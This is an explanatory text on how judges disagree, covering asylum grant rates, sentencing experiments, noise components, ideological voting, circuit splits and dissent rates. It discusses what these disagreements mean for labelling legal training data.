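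### Abandoned and withdrawn claims

Fischman counted full and conditional grants as wins and every other outcome as a loss, including abandonment or withdrawal by the applicant. Conditional grants went to applicants who feared coercive population control, because an annual quota limited how many such claims could succeed.

Many researchers drop abandoned and withdrawn claims because no judge ruled on them. Fischman found that applicants were more likely to give up when they had drawn a judge who seldom granted asylum. Dropping these claims therefore removes more cases from strict judges than from lenient ones, so the remaining cases are no longer comparable.

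In a made-up example, two judges each receive 100 similar claims. The lenient judge grants 60 and denies 35, and applicants abandon the other 5. The strict judge grants 20 and denies 50, and applicants abandon the other 30. Over all claims, the grant rates are 60 and 20 percent, a gap of 40 points. Without the abandoned claims, the rates are 63 and 29 percent, and the gap shrinks to about 35 points. If the abandoned claims were mostly weak, the strict judge's remaining cases are stronger than the lenient judge's, so the 35-point gap no longer compares similar cases.

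Keeping every claim preserves the benefit of random assignment, but it also counts two judges as agreeing on a claim that would have been abandoned before either of them. It is safer to include abandoned claims when calculating how much judges differ, and to mark them separately so that a model doesn't learn from them that the applicant's fear was unfounded.

### Consistent judges who are wrong

A low inconsistency rate does not imply legal accuracy. Fischman imagines two judges who decide every case wrongly and in the same way, so their inconsistency rate is zero. If a third judge joins the court and decides every case correctly, two of the three possible pairs of judges always disagree. The inconsistency rate rises to 67 percent, while the error rate falls from 100 to 67 percent.

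The curve has the same limitation. Decision rates can't reveal an error that every judge makes, so if all the judges on a court grant 5.5 percent of claims, the average rate on the U.S. immigration bench by June 2026, the curve gives a minimum error rate of zero. If the law required a grant in 25 percent of the cases, each judge would be wrong in at least 19.5 percent of them.

One way to limit this problem is to assume that an outcome is correct if nearly all judges agree on it. Fischman notes a philosophical basis for this assumption: if law consists of social facts, such as the practice of legal officials, then judges' consensus about a case partly determines what the law is. The assumption requires the judges in the data to represent the wider legal community, so it would be hard to defend for judges selected for their willingness to deny claims.

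### Leniency and consistency

Fischman's inconsistency rate combines two kinds of disagreement. One judge may require a stronger claim than another, or two equally strict judges may approve different claims. Norris (2017) separated the two in *Judicial Errors*, a working paper on refugee cases in the Federal Court of Canada. He defined inconsistency more narrowly than Fischman, as disagreement between judges with the same approval rate.

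The Canadian court decides in two rounds. A person whom the refugee board has turned down first asks a judge for permission to challenge the refusal, which the judge should give if the case is arguable. A second judge, often a different one, then holds a full hearing. Assignment is close to random in both rounds. In Norris's model, each claim has a strength $r$, and a judge approves it if

$$r > \gamma + \varepsilon.$$

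The threshold $\gamma$ represents the judge's strictness, and $\varepsilon$ is a random error in how she perceives the claim. The wider the spread of $\varepsilon$, the less consistent the judge.

The second round makes it possible to tell the two apart. Suppose two first-round judges each approve 20 of 100 similar applications. At the full hearing, 12 of the applications approved by the first judge succeed, compared with 8 of those approved by the second. The judges are equally lenient, but the first was better at picking claims that other judges also find strong.

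Norris estimates that equally lenient judges disagree on 13.2 percent of cases, and that an equally lenient colleague would reject 57.6 percent of the applications that the average judge approves. Together, the two figures imply an approval rate of roughly 11 or 12 percent. Two judges who approved that share of applications at random would disagree on about 20 percent, so the actual judges are closer to random choice than to full agreement. Comparing approval rates would miss this disagreement, because the difference in rates gives only a lower bound on disagreement, which is zero when the rates are equal.

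Norris calculates that if every applicant had received a full hearing, about 11,400 cases would have succeeded between 1995 and 2012 instead of 3,700. He also finds that judges become more consistent with experience, especially in their first year, and that judges in their first five years are less consistent when their workload is heavy. He attributes the disagreement mostly to mistakes in assessing claims rather than to different ideologies or readings of the statute, though he calls the evidence for this suggestive.

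The effect of workload is good evidence for noise, because the law does not require a different result in a busy month. The effect of experience is more ambiguous, since new judges may be learning to assess claims accurately or adopting their colleagues' habits. The model assumes that all judges are trying to measure the same strength $r$. If one judge puts most weight on whether the applicant is truthful and another on whether the police in his home country could protect him, both may have a defensible reading of the law, but the model would treat the difference as random error. Despite the paper's title, Norris measures inconsistency in Fischman's sense, not legal error, because the second judge provides another opinion on the claim and has no independent access to the right answer.

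### Whether determinacy can be measured

Allen argues in *Empirical doctrine* that no empirical method could measure how far legal doctrine determines outcomes. Researchers can observe how judges use statutes and precedents and measure how predictable decisions are. But to find out how often the law requires one result, they would first need a test of which results are legally correct, and Allen maintains that adopting such a test would violate basic features of the legal institution they are studying. She also warns against using predictability as a substitute, because decisions are often predictable for reasons unrelated to doctrine.

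This objection is decisive against inferring an indeterminacy rate directly from court data. If every judge on a court denies every claim from a certain country, the law may require those denials, or the judges may share a prejudice. The objection has less force against the curve, because Fischman leaves the indeterminacy rate open and calculates only what each possible value implies about error. He and Allen agree that decisions alone can't show which value is right. Allen's argument does count against the assumption that near-unanimous judges must be correct, because that assumption again treats predictability as evidence of what the law requires.

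Fischman's later work on how many appeals are easy needs a less demanding idea of legal correctness. It assumes that reasonable judges should not disagree in easy cases, rather than asking whether the law requires one outcome. He uses judges' disagreements to estimate which combinations of hard cases and clear errors are possible. In asylum appeals in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, he found widespread disagreement, which implies many hard cases, many clear errors or both. Votes in labor and environmental cases in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, were consistent with 90 percent easy cases and 1 percent clear errors.

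That result fits many judges' claim that only about a tenth of their cases are hard, but other combinations could produce the same votes. Some of the agreement may also come from the judges' discussions before the vote.

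## Studies in which several judges decide the same case

When several judges decide the same case separately, researchers can count the disagreements instead of estimating their range from decision rates. They can also see which cases divide the judges and whether the same judges are always the strict ones. Courts have little reason to decide one case several times, so much of this evidence comes from experiments. The best-known experiments concern federal criminal sentences in the United States before the 1987 guidelines.

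### The Second Circuit experiment

*The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) reports an experiment that the federal trial judges of New York, Connecticut and Vermont ran on themselves. Fifty judges took part, including all 43 in active service. Over six weeks, they received 30 presentence reports, in which a probation officer describes the offense and the offender's background, and replied with the sentences they would impose. The first 20 reports came from real cases, with names and places changed, and were representative of the courts' usual caseload. No judge received a case that he or she had sentenced.

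In 16 of those 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the offender should go to prison. Excluding the five most severe and five least severe sentences in each case still left disagreement in 12 cases. In an extortion case, the sentences ranged from 3 years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. Parole would have narrowed that gap, since the offender could have applied for release after one year under the lightest sentence and after six years and eight months under the heaviest. But parole could not resolve disagreements over whether to impose prison or probation. When William Austin and Thomas Williams surveyed 47 judges in 1977, the recommended sentences for one burglary ranged from 30 days to five years, according to a book review on Econlib.

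In a case of postal embezzlement, five of the ten judges from the smaller districts chose prison terms of two to six months and five chose probation. Ten judges form 45 pairs, and 25 of those pairs (56 percent) disagree about prison. The soft label for "prison" is 0.5. A court's own records would have contained only one of these ten decisions, so they would not have shown the disagreement.

Partridge and Eldridge also checked whether the same judges were always the severe ones. They took the 13 cases that nearly all the judges had sentenced and ranked the judges in each case from 1 (most severe) to 50. Twenty-nine judges had an average rank within three places of the midpoint. About 27 would have done so if the ranks in each case had been random, so most judges showed little sign of a general tendency toward severity or leniency. One judge with an average rank of 27 gave the second most severe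 sentence in one case and the least severe in another. There were a few exceptions, including the most severe judge, who averaged 5.4 and never ranked below about 11th.

Ranks can exaggerate these reversals. When most judges choose two or three years of probation, a slightly longer term moves a judge up many places. The ranking therefore shows that judges' general severity is a poor guide to who will be harsh in a given case, but it does not measure how much their sentences differ in years of prison.

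Partridge and Eldridge found no visible effect of experience on disagreement. The 32 judges appointed by August 1968 disagreed about as much as the 18 appointed from July 1971 on. But Partridge and Eldridge could easily have missed a modest effect, because their test could generally detect only differences of about 40 percentage points between groups. Norris found that Canadian judges did become more consistent with experience, but mainly in their first year.

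### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein later named the sources of such variation in their book *Noise* (2021), which they also summarized in Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*. Level noise is the variation in judges' average severity. Pattern noise is the remaining variation that arises when judges react differently to particular kinds of case, for example when one is harsher on fraud and another on robbery. Occasion noise is the variation in one judge's decisions on the same case at different times, perhaps because she is tired or in a hurry.

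The invented sentences below, in years of prison, show how to separate them.

| | Theft | Fraud | Robbery | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 3 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Judge B | 2 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Judge C | 1 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| Case average | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 |

Write the sentence that judge $j$ gives in case $i$ as

$$y_{ij} = \mu + c_i + l_j + p_{ij},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $c_i$ is how far the case's average lies from it, $l_j$ is how far the judge's average lies from it, and $p_{ij}$ is the remainder. Judge C is one year stricter than average and the theft draws three years less than average, so the first three terms predict 5 − 3 + 1 = 3 years. She gives 1 year, which leaves a remainder of −2. The strictest judge in the table is the most lenient one on theft.

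The squared distances of the nine sentences from the overall average add up to 84. Differences between the cases account for 54 of this (64 percent), the judges' general levels for 6 (7 percent) and the remainders for 24 (29 percent). Only the judges' general levels and the remainders make judges disagree about the same case, and the remainders account for four fifths of that disagreement. Replacing the strictest and the most lenient judge with more typical colleagues would therefore do little to reduce disagreement in this court.

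The remainders may contain occasion noise as well as pattern noise. Judge A gave the thief 3 years, two more than her general level predicts. She may always be hard on thieves, or she may have had a bad morning. Finding out would require her to sentence the same thief several times. Her average sentence would estimate her stable reaction to the case, and the spread around it would estimate the occasion noise.

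### The 1981 survey of federal judges

For *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981), interviewers visited 264 federal trial judges in their offices in late 1979. The main analysis covers 208 of them. Each judge sentenced 16 invented offenders, described on cards with seven facts apiece. The cards varied the offense (bank robbery or fraud), the offender's age and criminal record, his role in the crime, the amount of money involved, whether he had pleaded guilty, and either the use of a weapon or membership in a criminal organization. Judges could impose any combination of prison, supervision and a fine. The average prison term was seven years.

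The table shows the percentage of the variation in each part of the sentence that came from the case, the judge's general level and interactions. The interactions correspond to the remainders in the invented example.

| | Case | Judge's level | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to imprison | 37 | 10 | 53 |
| Length of prison term | 45 | 21 | 34 |
| Length of supervision | 1 | 55 | 44 |
| Amount of fine | 4 | 38 | 58 |

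For prison terms, Clancy and colleagues traced 22.8 of the 34 points to judges' different reactions to single facts. About half of that, 11.7 points, came from the offense, because some judges punished robbery far more heavily than fraud and others distinguished less between the two. Another 4.8 points came from the offender's record. Pattern noise in prison terms was therefore probably about as large as level noise. The comparison is inexact because a judge who was in a harsh mood while reading several robbery cards would look like a judge who is hard on robbers.

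No judge sentenced the same card twice, so the survey gives no figure for occasion noise. Clancy and colleagues inferred that they had probably understated the total disparity. However, each judge's mood during the interview had already affected the answers, so the data include occasion noise, though it can't be separated from the other variation.

The percentages also depend on the choice of cases. The cards used extremes, such as no previous arrests versus twelve arrests and four convictions, or less than $1,000 versus more than $100,000. With 16 similar bank robberies, differences between cases would have explained a smaller share of the variation and differences between judges a larger one, even if every judge had kept the same habits. A developer therefore can't apply this survey's 21 percent to another court.

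Some of the disagreement reflected the judges' different goals. Each judge named the main goal of the sentence for four of the offenders. A majority chose the same goal in only three of the 16 cases, and each time it was to deter other people from crime. In about half of the cases, judges who wanted to keep the offender away from the public gave the longest terms and judges who wanted to rehabilitate him gave the shortest. The judges named these goals after the sentencing task, so some may have been justifying sentences they had already chosen.

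The judges also differed about how severe a given punishment is. Two judges may think a robbery equally serious, but one gives three years and the other five because the first considers three years a very heavy sentence. In an analysis that combined prison, supervision and fines into one measure of severity, these perceptions accounted for 39 percent of the variation, compared with 16 percent for general harshness or leniency. A data set that records only "36 months" does not show how severe the judge thought that sentence was.

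Kahneman (2021) cites the survey in *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’* as evidence of noise, which he describes as the variability of errors. But the calculation measures how far judges differ from each other, and it would give the same percentages if every sentence were lawful and well considered. Partridge and Eldridge thought their data fully compatible with each judge having a rational and consistent approach, though the judges as a group would have used several different approaches. "Level noise" and "pattern noise" are therefore forms of label variation, and calling them label noise requires a further argument that each case had a correct sentence.

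### Modelling the three components

A developer can model level noise if the data identify the judge and the judges hear comparable cases. For a yes-or-no outcome such as asylum, the model might be

$$\log\frac{P(\text{grant})}{1-P(\text{grant})} = f(x) + b_j,$$

where $f(x)$ depends on the facts and $b_j$ is one number for each judge. After training, the developer can set $b_j$ to the court's average and ask how a typically strict judge would decide. This stops a prediction from depending on who heard the most similar past cases. It doesn't show that the average judge has set the threshold where the law puts it.

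Modeling pattern noise requires estimating a separate number for each judge's reaction to each important fact, which takes many more decisions. If a judge grants about half of all claims and has decided 100, 50 from political activists and 50 from religious converts, the standard error of the difference between her two grant rates is 10 percentage points, twice that of her overall grant rate. Most legal standards depend on more than one such distinction. A model with too few decisions per judge will either miss these patterns or fit random variation as if it were a pattern.

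To isolate occasion noise, researchers need the same judge to decide the same case more than once, and court records hardly ever contain such repeated decisions. A case that comes back after an appeal doesn't count, because the judge now has the appeal court's instructions. An experimenter could get repeated decisions by showing judges a disguised version of a file they had decided some months earlier. Studies of hunger or mood can suggest why a judge's decisions vary, but they don't show which of her recorded labels would have been different on another day.

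### Paper files and real defendants

The judges in these experiments heard no lawyers, wrote no reasons and imposed no real sentences. Real proceedings might reduce disagreement, because lawyers can point out a fact that a hurried reader missed, and a judge who has to explain an unusual sentence may reconsider it.

Partridge and Eldridge conceded that their judges had probably taken less care than in court, since a few of the sentences were unlawful. They were less worried that the judges hadn't met the defendants. A defendant who makes a good impression may get a lower sentence from every judge, but he would narrow the spread only if he made the severe judges more lenient or the lenient ones more severe. This argument works better for demeanor than for advocacy, because a good lawyer argues against whatever leaning the judge shows. The disagreement was about the same when they looked only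 at eight cases involving offenses that nearly all the judges knew well, and when they looked only at judges with more than five years on the bench.

The 1981 cards are more open to the objection because they gave the judges only seven facts. Clancy and colleagues answered that people who make sentencing and parole decisions rely on about five factors, according to earlier research. But they described their figures as indicators of disagreement, not precise measures of disparity in real sentences.

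Better evidence comes from sentencing councils, meetings at which federal judges discussed real offenders' sentences before imposing them. Diamond and Zeisel (1975), in *Sentencing Councils*, studied the councils in Chicago and Brooklyn. The judges recommended sentences before they conferred, so each case had several independent labels. Clancy and colleagues cite the results as evidence of serious disparity. Discussion reduced that disparity by only about 10 percent in each court. One proposed remedy was to make the sentencing judge adopt the median recommendation, much as a developer turns several annotators' answers into one hard label.

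Evidence from the councils only partly addresses the complaint about consequences. The offender was awaiting a real sentence, but the colleagues who gave advice did not have to impose it, and they worked mainly from the file. Judges still disagreed when the punishment was real.

It is less certain whether councils made judges' sentences more alike over the years. *The Effects of Sentencing Councils on Sentencing Disparity* (1981), by the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, compared sentences before and after Chicago, Detroit and Brooklyn introduced councils. Across 30 combinations of court, crime and type of sentence, disparity rose in eight, fell in seven and did not change in 15. None of the decreases were in Brooklyn. Three judges there hurried through many cases while colleagues waited their turn, and the Center suggested that they learned where they differed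 but didn't have time to resolve it. For a third of the combinations, the study measured only how often offenders went to prison, and a change in that rate could mean either more disparity or less. The Center called its findings tentative, but they are consistent with the earlier experiment, in which Brooklyn's judges disagreed widely despite at least two years of council meetings.

Sentencing before 1987 also differed from applying a standard such as "well-founded fear". One judge could choose five years and another ten, both within a statute that had no rule for choosing between those terms. An asylum judge has a legal test to apply and precedents on what satisfies it. These sentencing experiments show how far judges can diverge when the law gives them little direction, and they may disagree less when applying a standard.

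Judges also disagree in fully argued cases with written reasons. *Charting the Influences on the Judicial Mind* (Sisk, Heise and Morriss, 1998) examines the 1988 decisions of hundreds of federal trial judges on whether the new sentencing guidelines were constitutional. The legal question was identical and the parties had a real stake in the answer, yet some judges upheld the guidelines and others struck them down. However, the judges were interpreting the Constitution rather than applying a standard to one person's facts, and those who ruled later could read their colleagues' earlier opinions.

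## Ideological voting and circuit splits

The trial judges who ruled on the new sentencing guidelines disagreed about what the Constitution allows, while the judges in the sentencing experiments disagreed about how to apply the same law. Both kinds of disagreement produce conflicting labels, but they call for different treatment. There is evidence of both in the U.S. courts of appeals, where judges' votes on similar cases depend partly on which party's president appointed them, and courts in different regions sometimes follow different rules.

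### Votes by party of the appointing president

A federal court of appeals usually assigns each case to a randomly chosen panel of three judges, so judges appointed by Republican and Democratic presidents on the same court hear similar cases. Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman (2004), in *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, compared 14,874 votes from 4,958 published decisions in areas of law where they expected political views to matter. They coded every vote as liberal or conservative. For example, a vote to give any relief to someone who sued for sex discrimination counted as liberal.

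Democratic appointees cast liberal votes 51 percent of the time and Republican appointees 38 percent, a gap of 13 points. The table breaks this down by area of law. The last column shows how much more often judges voted in the stated direction when both of their panel colleagues were Democratic appointees than when both were Republican appointees.

| Area of law and vote counted | Republican appointees (%) | Democratic appointees (%) | Party gap (points) | Effect of colleagues (points) |
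|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action, for the program | 48 | 74 | 26 | 26 |
| Death penalty, for the defendant | 20 | 42 | 22 | 1 |
| Abortion, for abortion rights | 49 | 70 | 21 | 7 |
| Campaign finance, for the restriction | 28 | 46 | 18 | 24 |
| Environmental rules, against the industry challenge | 46 | 64 | 18 | 19 |
| Disability discrimination, for the plaintiff | 26 | 43 | 17 | 21 |
| Sex discrimination, for the plaintiff | 35 | 51 | 16 | 21 |
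| Owners' liability for a company's debts, for the plaintiff | 27 | 41 | 14 | 26 |
| State interference with contracts, for the challenger | 24 | 30 | 6 | 26 |
| Race discrimination at work, for the plaintiff | 35 | 41 | 6 | 4 |
| Congress's power over commerce, for the federal law | 95 | 99 | 4 | 1 |
| Criminal appeals, for the defendant | 33 | 36 | 3 | 0 |
| Government takings of property, for the owner | 23 | 20 | −3 | 0 |

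Some of these gaps could be due to chance. The campaign finance gap is based on only 55 cases, and neither it nor the two 6-point gaps are statistically significant. The percentages also pool courts with different caseloads and shares of Republican appointees, which could distort the comparison. But party still mattered in a regression that adjusted for the court and the area of law.

Across all appeals, the gap is probably smaller than 13 points, because Sunstein and colleagues chose contentious subjects and left out unpublished opinions, most of which deal with easy cases.

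They expected a gap in criminal appeals and took those cases from three courts with a reputation for sharp ideological divisions, but found no significant difference. They also found none in disputes over takings of property. In challenges to Congress's power over commerce, both groups upheld nearly every law. Similar rates don't prove that the judges agreed, because a comparison by party detects only disagreement along party lines.

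Even where there is a gap, party is a weak predictor of a single vote. Suppose each party's appointees cast half of the votes in the whole sample. Always guessing "conservative" would be right 55.5 percent of the time. Guessing "liberal" for Democratic appointees and "conservative" for Republican appointees would be right 56.5 percent of the time. Party is more useful for estimating the probability of a liberal vote, which would be 51 percent for Democratic appointees and 38 percent for Republican appointees, instead of about 45 percent for everyone.

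### The effect of colleagues

Excluding the three areas with no meaningful party gap, Democratic appointees cast liberal votes 63 percent of the time when they sat with two other Democratic appointees and 45 percent when they sat with two Republican appointees. Republican appointees cast liberal votes 44 percent of the time with two Democratic appointees and 30 percent with two other Republican appointees. Judges from the two parties therefore cast liberal votes about equally often when both colleagues were from the other party. In abortion and death penalty cases, however, judges' votes differed by party but hardly changed with their colleagues' party.

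These shifts affect case outcomes. Over all 13 areas, panels of three Democratic appointees reached a liberal result 61 percent of the time, and panels of three Republican appointees did so 34 percent of the time. If judges had voted independently at their overall rates of 51 percent for Democratic appointees and 38 percent for Republican appointees, the panel figures would have been about 51 and 32 percent, a gap of 19 points instead of 27. Panels with two Democratic appointees and one Republican appointee reached a liberal result only 50 percent of the time, although the Democratic appointees had enough votes to decide the case.

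Fischman and Law (2009), in *What Is Judicial Ideology, and How Should We Measure It?*, list three explanations for weaker ideological voting on mixed panels. The lone judge may restrain the other two by threatening to expose a departure from precedent. Judges may compromise to avoid the work of writing and answering a dissent, or they may persuade each other. Because all three explanations predict the same pattern, researchers can't tell from the votes alone which is right. This matters for labels because a judge's vote expresses her view if she changed her mind in discussion, but not if she went along to save trouble.

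Panel effects also make a panel's vote a poor estimate of what the whole court thinks. Panels of three Republican appointees upheld affirmative action programs in 37 percent of cases, and panels of three Democratic appointees did so in 85 percent. If the cases were comparable, at least 48 percent of them would have come out differently before the other kind of panel. A developer who turned a unanimous vote from either kind into a soft label of 1 or 0 would be marking the outcome as certain when the court as a whole was divided.

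### Measuring ideology

The party of the appointing president is a proxy for a judge's political views. Fischman and Law compare measuring those views to finding out whether a man likes tofu. A researcher could guess from his living in St. Louis rather than Tokyo, or could look at what he buys. The guess may be wrong about him even if it is right about most people in both cities. Party has the same weakness because it treats all judges appointed by one party's presidents as alike.

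*Comparing Circuits* uses Judicial Common Space scores, a finer proxy, to examine whether some courts of appeals are more liberal than others. If an appeals judge's home-state senators belong to the president's party, she gets their score, since presidents often let such senators influence the choice. Otherwise, she gets the president's score. The scale runs continuously from liberal to conservative, so it can distinguish a moderate president's appointees from those of a more partisan one. The scores are still based on the politicians behind the appointment rather than the judge.

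Researchers can instead estimate a judge's ideology from her votes, but this can become circular. If a judge votes for employees in 20 of 100 discrimination cases and a researcher scores her as conservative for that reason, the score can't explain those votes because it only summarizes them. He can avoid this by calculating the score from 50 of the cases and testing it on the other 50. If the score predicts well, she has a stable tendency, but it may not be political. She may require stronger evidence of discrimination than her colleagues do.

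Scores from another court or another area of law also avoid using the same votes twice. Researchers who use them must assume that a judge's leanings carry over, though a judge who is conservative on abortion may be liberal on asylum. Fischman and Law found that estimates of ideology's influence can differ significantly depending on the measure, and that measures based on judges' behavior did better in their tests than the popular proxies.

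None of these measures shows why a judge voted a certain way. Chief Justice Rehnquist had a long conservative record, but he wrote the Supreme Court's 2000 opinion upholding *Miranda v. Arizona*, the liberal precedent that requires police to warn suspects of their rights. He may have felt bound by precedent, but he may also have joined the majority so that he could write a narrow opinion himself, since otherwise the more liberal Justice Stevens would have assigned it. A data set would record the same vote for either reason.

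### Judge Edwards's objection

Harry Edwards, a judge on the D.C. Circuit, objected to this kind of research. In a 1998 article on collegiality in that court, which Fischman and Law quote, he disputed that ideology "broadly influences decision making". He had complained in an earlier article that scholars portray judges as "knee-jerk ideologues" who decide cases without regard to the law, though he accepted that a judge's moral and political views unavoidably matter in certain cases.

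Richard Revesz, a law professor whose study of the same court had helped start the dispute, published a reply in 1999. Sunstein and colleagues cite his study and reply for the finding that, when industry challenged an environmental regulation, panels with a Republican majority reversed the agency more than 50 percent of the time and panels with a Democratic majority less than 15 percent. This gap of more than 35 points is hard to explain if judges' leanings hardly matter in such cases.

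But that is one type of case in one court, and the D.C. Circuit was also among the three courts where criminal appeals showed no significant party gap. Edwards's claim is more plausible for appeals in general. *The Behavior of Federal Judges* tentatively reports that ideology influences the courts of appeals significantly less than the Supreme Court, and Sunstein, Schkade and colleagues (2006) conclude in *Studying Judges with Numbers* that the law constrains judges even in hard cases.

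Edwards was also defending judges against the charge that they ignore the law, which a gap between the parties' appointees can't prove. Fischman and Law point out that the law often gives judges discretion. A judge who always uses hers in a conservative direction is acting ideologically, but she isn't breaking the law. It can also be hard to tell whether a reason is legal or political. Justice Scalia read the Constitution according to its original meaning because of his view of a judge's role in a democracy, and that view is arguably both. The 26-point gap in affirmative action cases might mean that Republican appointees misapplied the law, that Democratic appointees did, that both did, or that the law left room for either vote.

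### From one panel's vote to a region's law

A panel's decision can bind judges who would have voted the other way. The United States has twelve regional courts of appeals, each covering an area called a circuit, and a thirteenth for patents and some other subjects. *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the "law of the circuit" doctrine, which all thirteen have adopted. Under this doctrine, the first published panel decision on a question of federal law generally binds every later panel in that circuit. It no longer binds them if the legislature changes the law or if the decision is overruled by the Supreme Court or a later panel, usually the court sitting *en banc* with all or most of its judges. Trial courts in the circuit must also follow the decision.

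If the first panel to decide a question in one circuit happens to have three Republican appointees and the first in another has three Democratic appointees, the two circuits may adopt different rules partly by chance. Later panels must follow their circuit's rule whoever sits on them, so a Democratic appointee in the first circuit and a Republican appointee in the second must each apply a rule they might have rejected.

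*Legal Uniformity in American Courts* (Beim and Rader, 2019) defines a circuit split as two or more circuits issuing different legal rules about the same legal question. A split vote is a disagreement among judges of one court about one case. Circuit splits need not follow party lines, and many concern technical questions of tax or bankruptcy law.

### Counting circuit splits

Circuit splits are hard to count. One source is the Supreme Court's opinions, which often explain why the Court agreed to hear a case. *Which Splits?*, a *California Law Review* article that analyzes these explanations from 1925 to 2022, puts conflicts between lower courts at about half of the Court's docket. These opinions miss every split that the Court declined to resolve. Petitions to the Court cover more of those splits, but lawyers have a reason to exaggerate, since a split makes the Court more likely to take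 the case.

It can also be unclear whether two decisions conflict. Suppose one circuit rejects an asylum claim based on two threatening phone calls, and another accepts a claim based on a threatening letter and a police visit. The circuits may have different rules about threats, or they may have applied the same rule to different facts. In *Measuring Circuit Splits*, Bruhl (2014) warns that measures of how the Supreme Court handles conflicts are imprecise and may rest on biased samples, and that real precision may be infeasible.

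A simple count also gives every split the same weight. Grundfest (2024), in *Quantifying the Significance of Circuit Splits in Petitions for Certiorari*, argues that a split matters less when the circuits involved govern a smaller share of the disputes it affects. The same reasoning applies to how a split divides those disputes. If a share $q$ of them arise under one rule and the rest under the other, two randomly chosen disputes fall under different rules with probability

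$$2q(1-q).$$

This is 50 percent if the disputes divide evenly and 9.5 percent if one rule governs only 5 percent of them. Ten lopsided splits could therefore affect a data set less than two even ones, if all of them concern equally common questions.

Beim and Rader collected splits that arose between 2005 and 2013 and identified every circuit and case involved in each. The Supreme Court resolved one third of them, usually within three years. It was more likely to act when the disagreement was recent and spreading, when a judge had dissented, or when the federal government's lawyer before the Court asked for review. The remaining two thirds kept producing litigation, and the chance of a resolution did not rise over time. The newest splits in the sample were only about six years old when the article appeared, so the Court may yet resolve some of them. It sometimes acts very late, and *Which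 Splits?* mentions a conflict that had lasted 28 years. But the Court is taking fewer cases, and in 2026 the Congressional Research Service was still describing lasting differences in federal law between circuits.

### The same facts under two rules

The man with the leaflets never reported the two threatening phone calls to the police. Suppose Circuit A has held that anonymous threats can't support a "well-founded fear" unless the applicant reported them, while Circuit B requires no report. Suppose also that every judge applying Circuit B's rule would find his fear well founded. A judge in Circuit A must then deny his claim and a judge in Circuit B must grant it, so both labels are correct under the law that binds each judge.

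Now suppose that a data set contains 100 such claims from Circuit A and 300 from Circuit B, but doesn't record the court. Identical facts lead to 100 denials and 300 grants. A developer who believes that each claim has one right answer might conclude that at least a quarter of the labels are wrong. One who prefers soft labels might train the model to give a probability of 0.75. That number only reflects where the claims arose:

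$$P(\text{grant}\mid x) = \sum_c P(c\mid x)\,P(\text{grant}\mid x,c) = 0.25\times 0 + 0.75\times 1 = 0.75,$$

where $x$ stands for the facts and $c$ for the circuit. No judge in the example thinks that the man has a 75 percent claim.

Fischman's minimum error rate would be wrong in the same way, because it assumes that one body of law governs all the judges. The grant rate for such claims is 0 percent in one circuit and 100 percent in the other. If half of the judges sit in each circuit, all have equal caseloads, and no cases are indeterminate, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 50 percent, although no judge has made a mistake.

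The date of a decision matters for the same reason. If the Supreme Court adopts Circuit A's rule in 2024, judges in Circuit B must deny these claims from then on. Their earlier grants were correct at the time, but without dates, the training data would show one court deciding identical facts in opposite ways.

Circuit splits can't explain every difference between courts. The wide gap between Orlando and Atlanta in Chinese asylum cases has some other cause, because both cities are in the Eleventh Circuit. Differences between judges on the same immigration court in the same period can't come from a circuit split either.

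### Conditioning on the court and on ideology

Giving the model the circuit and the date removes the apparent conflict. In the example, the probability of a grant becomes 0 in Circuit A and 1 in Circuit B. However, the model then has fewer cases from which to learn each circuit's rule. A developer can reduce this problem by supplying the text of the binding rule instead of the court's name, which makes it possible to pool cases from circuits with the same rule. The developer can also let the model share what it learns about all other questions across circuits.

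Conditioning on the circuit will not remove all of the disagreement. Where a circuit has not yet decided the question, its trial judges may choose either rule, so the same split can appear among judges of a single court. Conditioning also doesn't settle which circuit read the statute correctly. If the Supreme Court later sides with Circuit A, the labels from Circuit B's earlier cases still reflect how its judges had to rule at the time, but they are poor examples of what the statute means. A developer has to choose whether the model should learn the circuit's law at the time or the meaning of the statute.

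A developer could add the judge's party in the same way, which might improve the model's predictions a little. But while the circuit identifies the law a judge was bound to apply, no law makes the meaning of "well-founded fear" depend on who appointed the judge. Party therefore helps predict a vote without showing which vote applied the standard well. Giving the model separate settings for each judge has the same limitation. A university that knew its panel could use the 48 and 74 percent rates to decide whether to settle a challenge to its affirmative action program, but a judge on that panel could not use them to decide how to vote.

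## Dissent rates and consensus norms

The dissent rate is the share of a court's cases with at least one dissenting vote. It leaves out judges who disagree with the rest of a panel but quietly join the decision, so a court can have a low rate even if its judges often disagree.

### Rates in different courts

In the term that ended in summer 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court decided 25 argued cases unanimously, or just under 44 percent (Fritze, 2026, *Takeaways from a divisive Supreme Court term that expanded Trump’s power*). The average over the past 20 years is 45 percent. Supreme Court Report's *October Term 2025* lists at least one dissent in 32 of 57 argued decisions, or 56 percent, counting a justice who agrees only in part as a dissenter. The unanimous share was higher in late June, at more than half of the first 46 decisions, but several of the most divisive cases were still to come (Fritze,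 2026, *It’s a 6-3 Supreme Court*).

Dissents are much rarer in the federal courts of appeals. *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* (Epstein, Landes and Posner, 2011) found dissents in 2.6 percent of the cases these courts decided on the merits from 1990 to 2007. In a random sample of 1,025 published opinions from 1989 to 1991, the rate was 7.8 percent. Published cases tend to be harder, and judges rarely dissent from unpublished decisions, which in most courts could not serve as precedent. A data set of published opinions will therefore have a higher dissent rate than the courts' whole caseload.

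The European Court of Human Rights reports the votes on each complaint and lets any judge add a separate opinion, which has allowed researchers to build a data set of its split votes. One judgment can be unanimous on the right to a fair trial and divided on the right to privacy, so the court's dissent rate depends on whether a researcher counts judgments or complaints. The Court of Justice of the European Union and France's Court of Cassation have rules against publishing dissents, so their recorded dissent rates are zero however much their judges disagree.

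### The cost of a dissent

Epstein, Landes and Posner, who was an appeals judge, use the term "dissent aversion" for a judge's reluctance to dissent even when she disagrees with the decision. A dissent takes time to write. It also makes work for the judge writing the majority opinion, who has to answer it and may be less accommodating in a later case. But dissenting lets a judge express her view and may influence the law.

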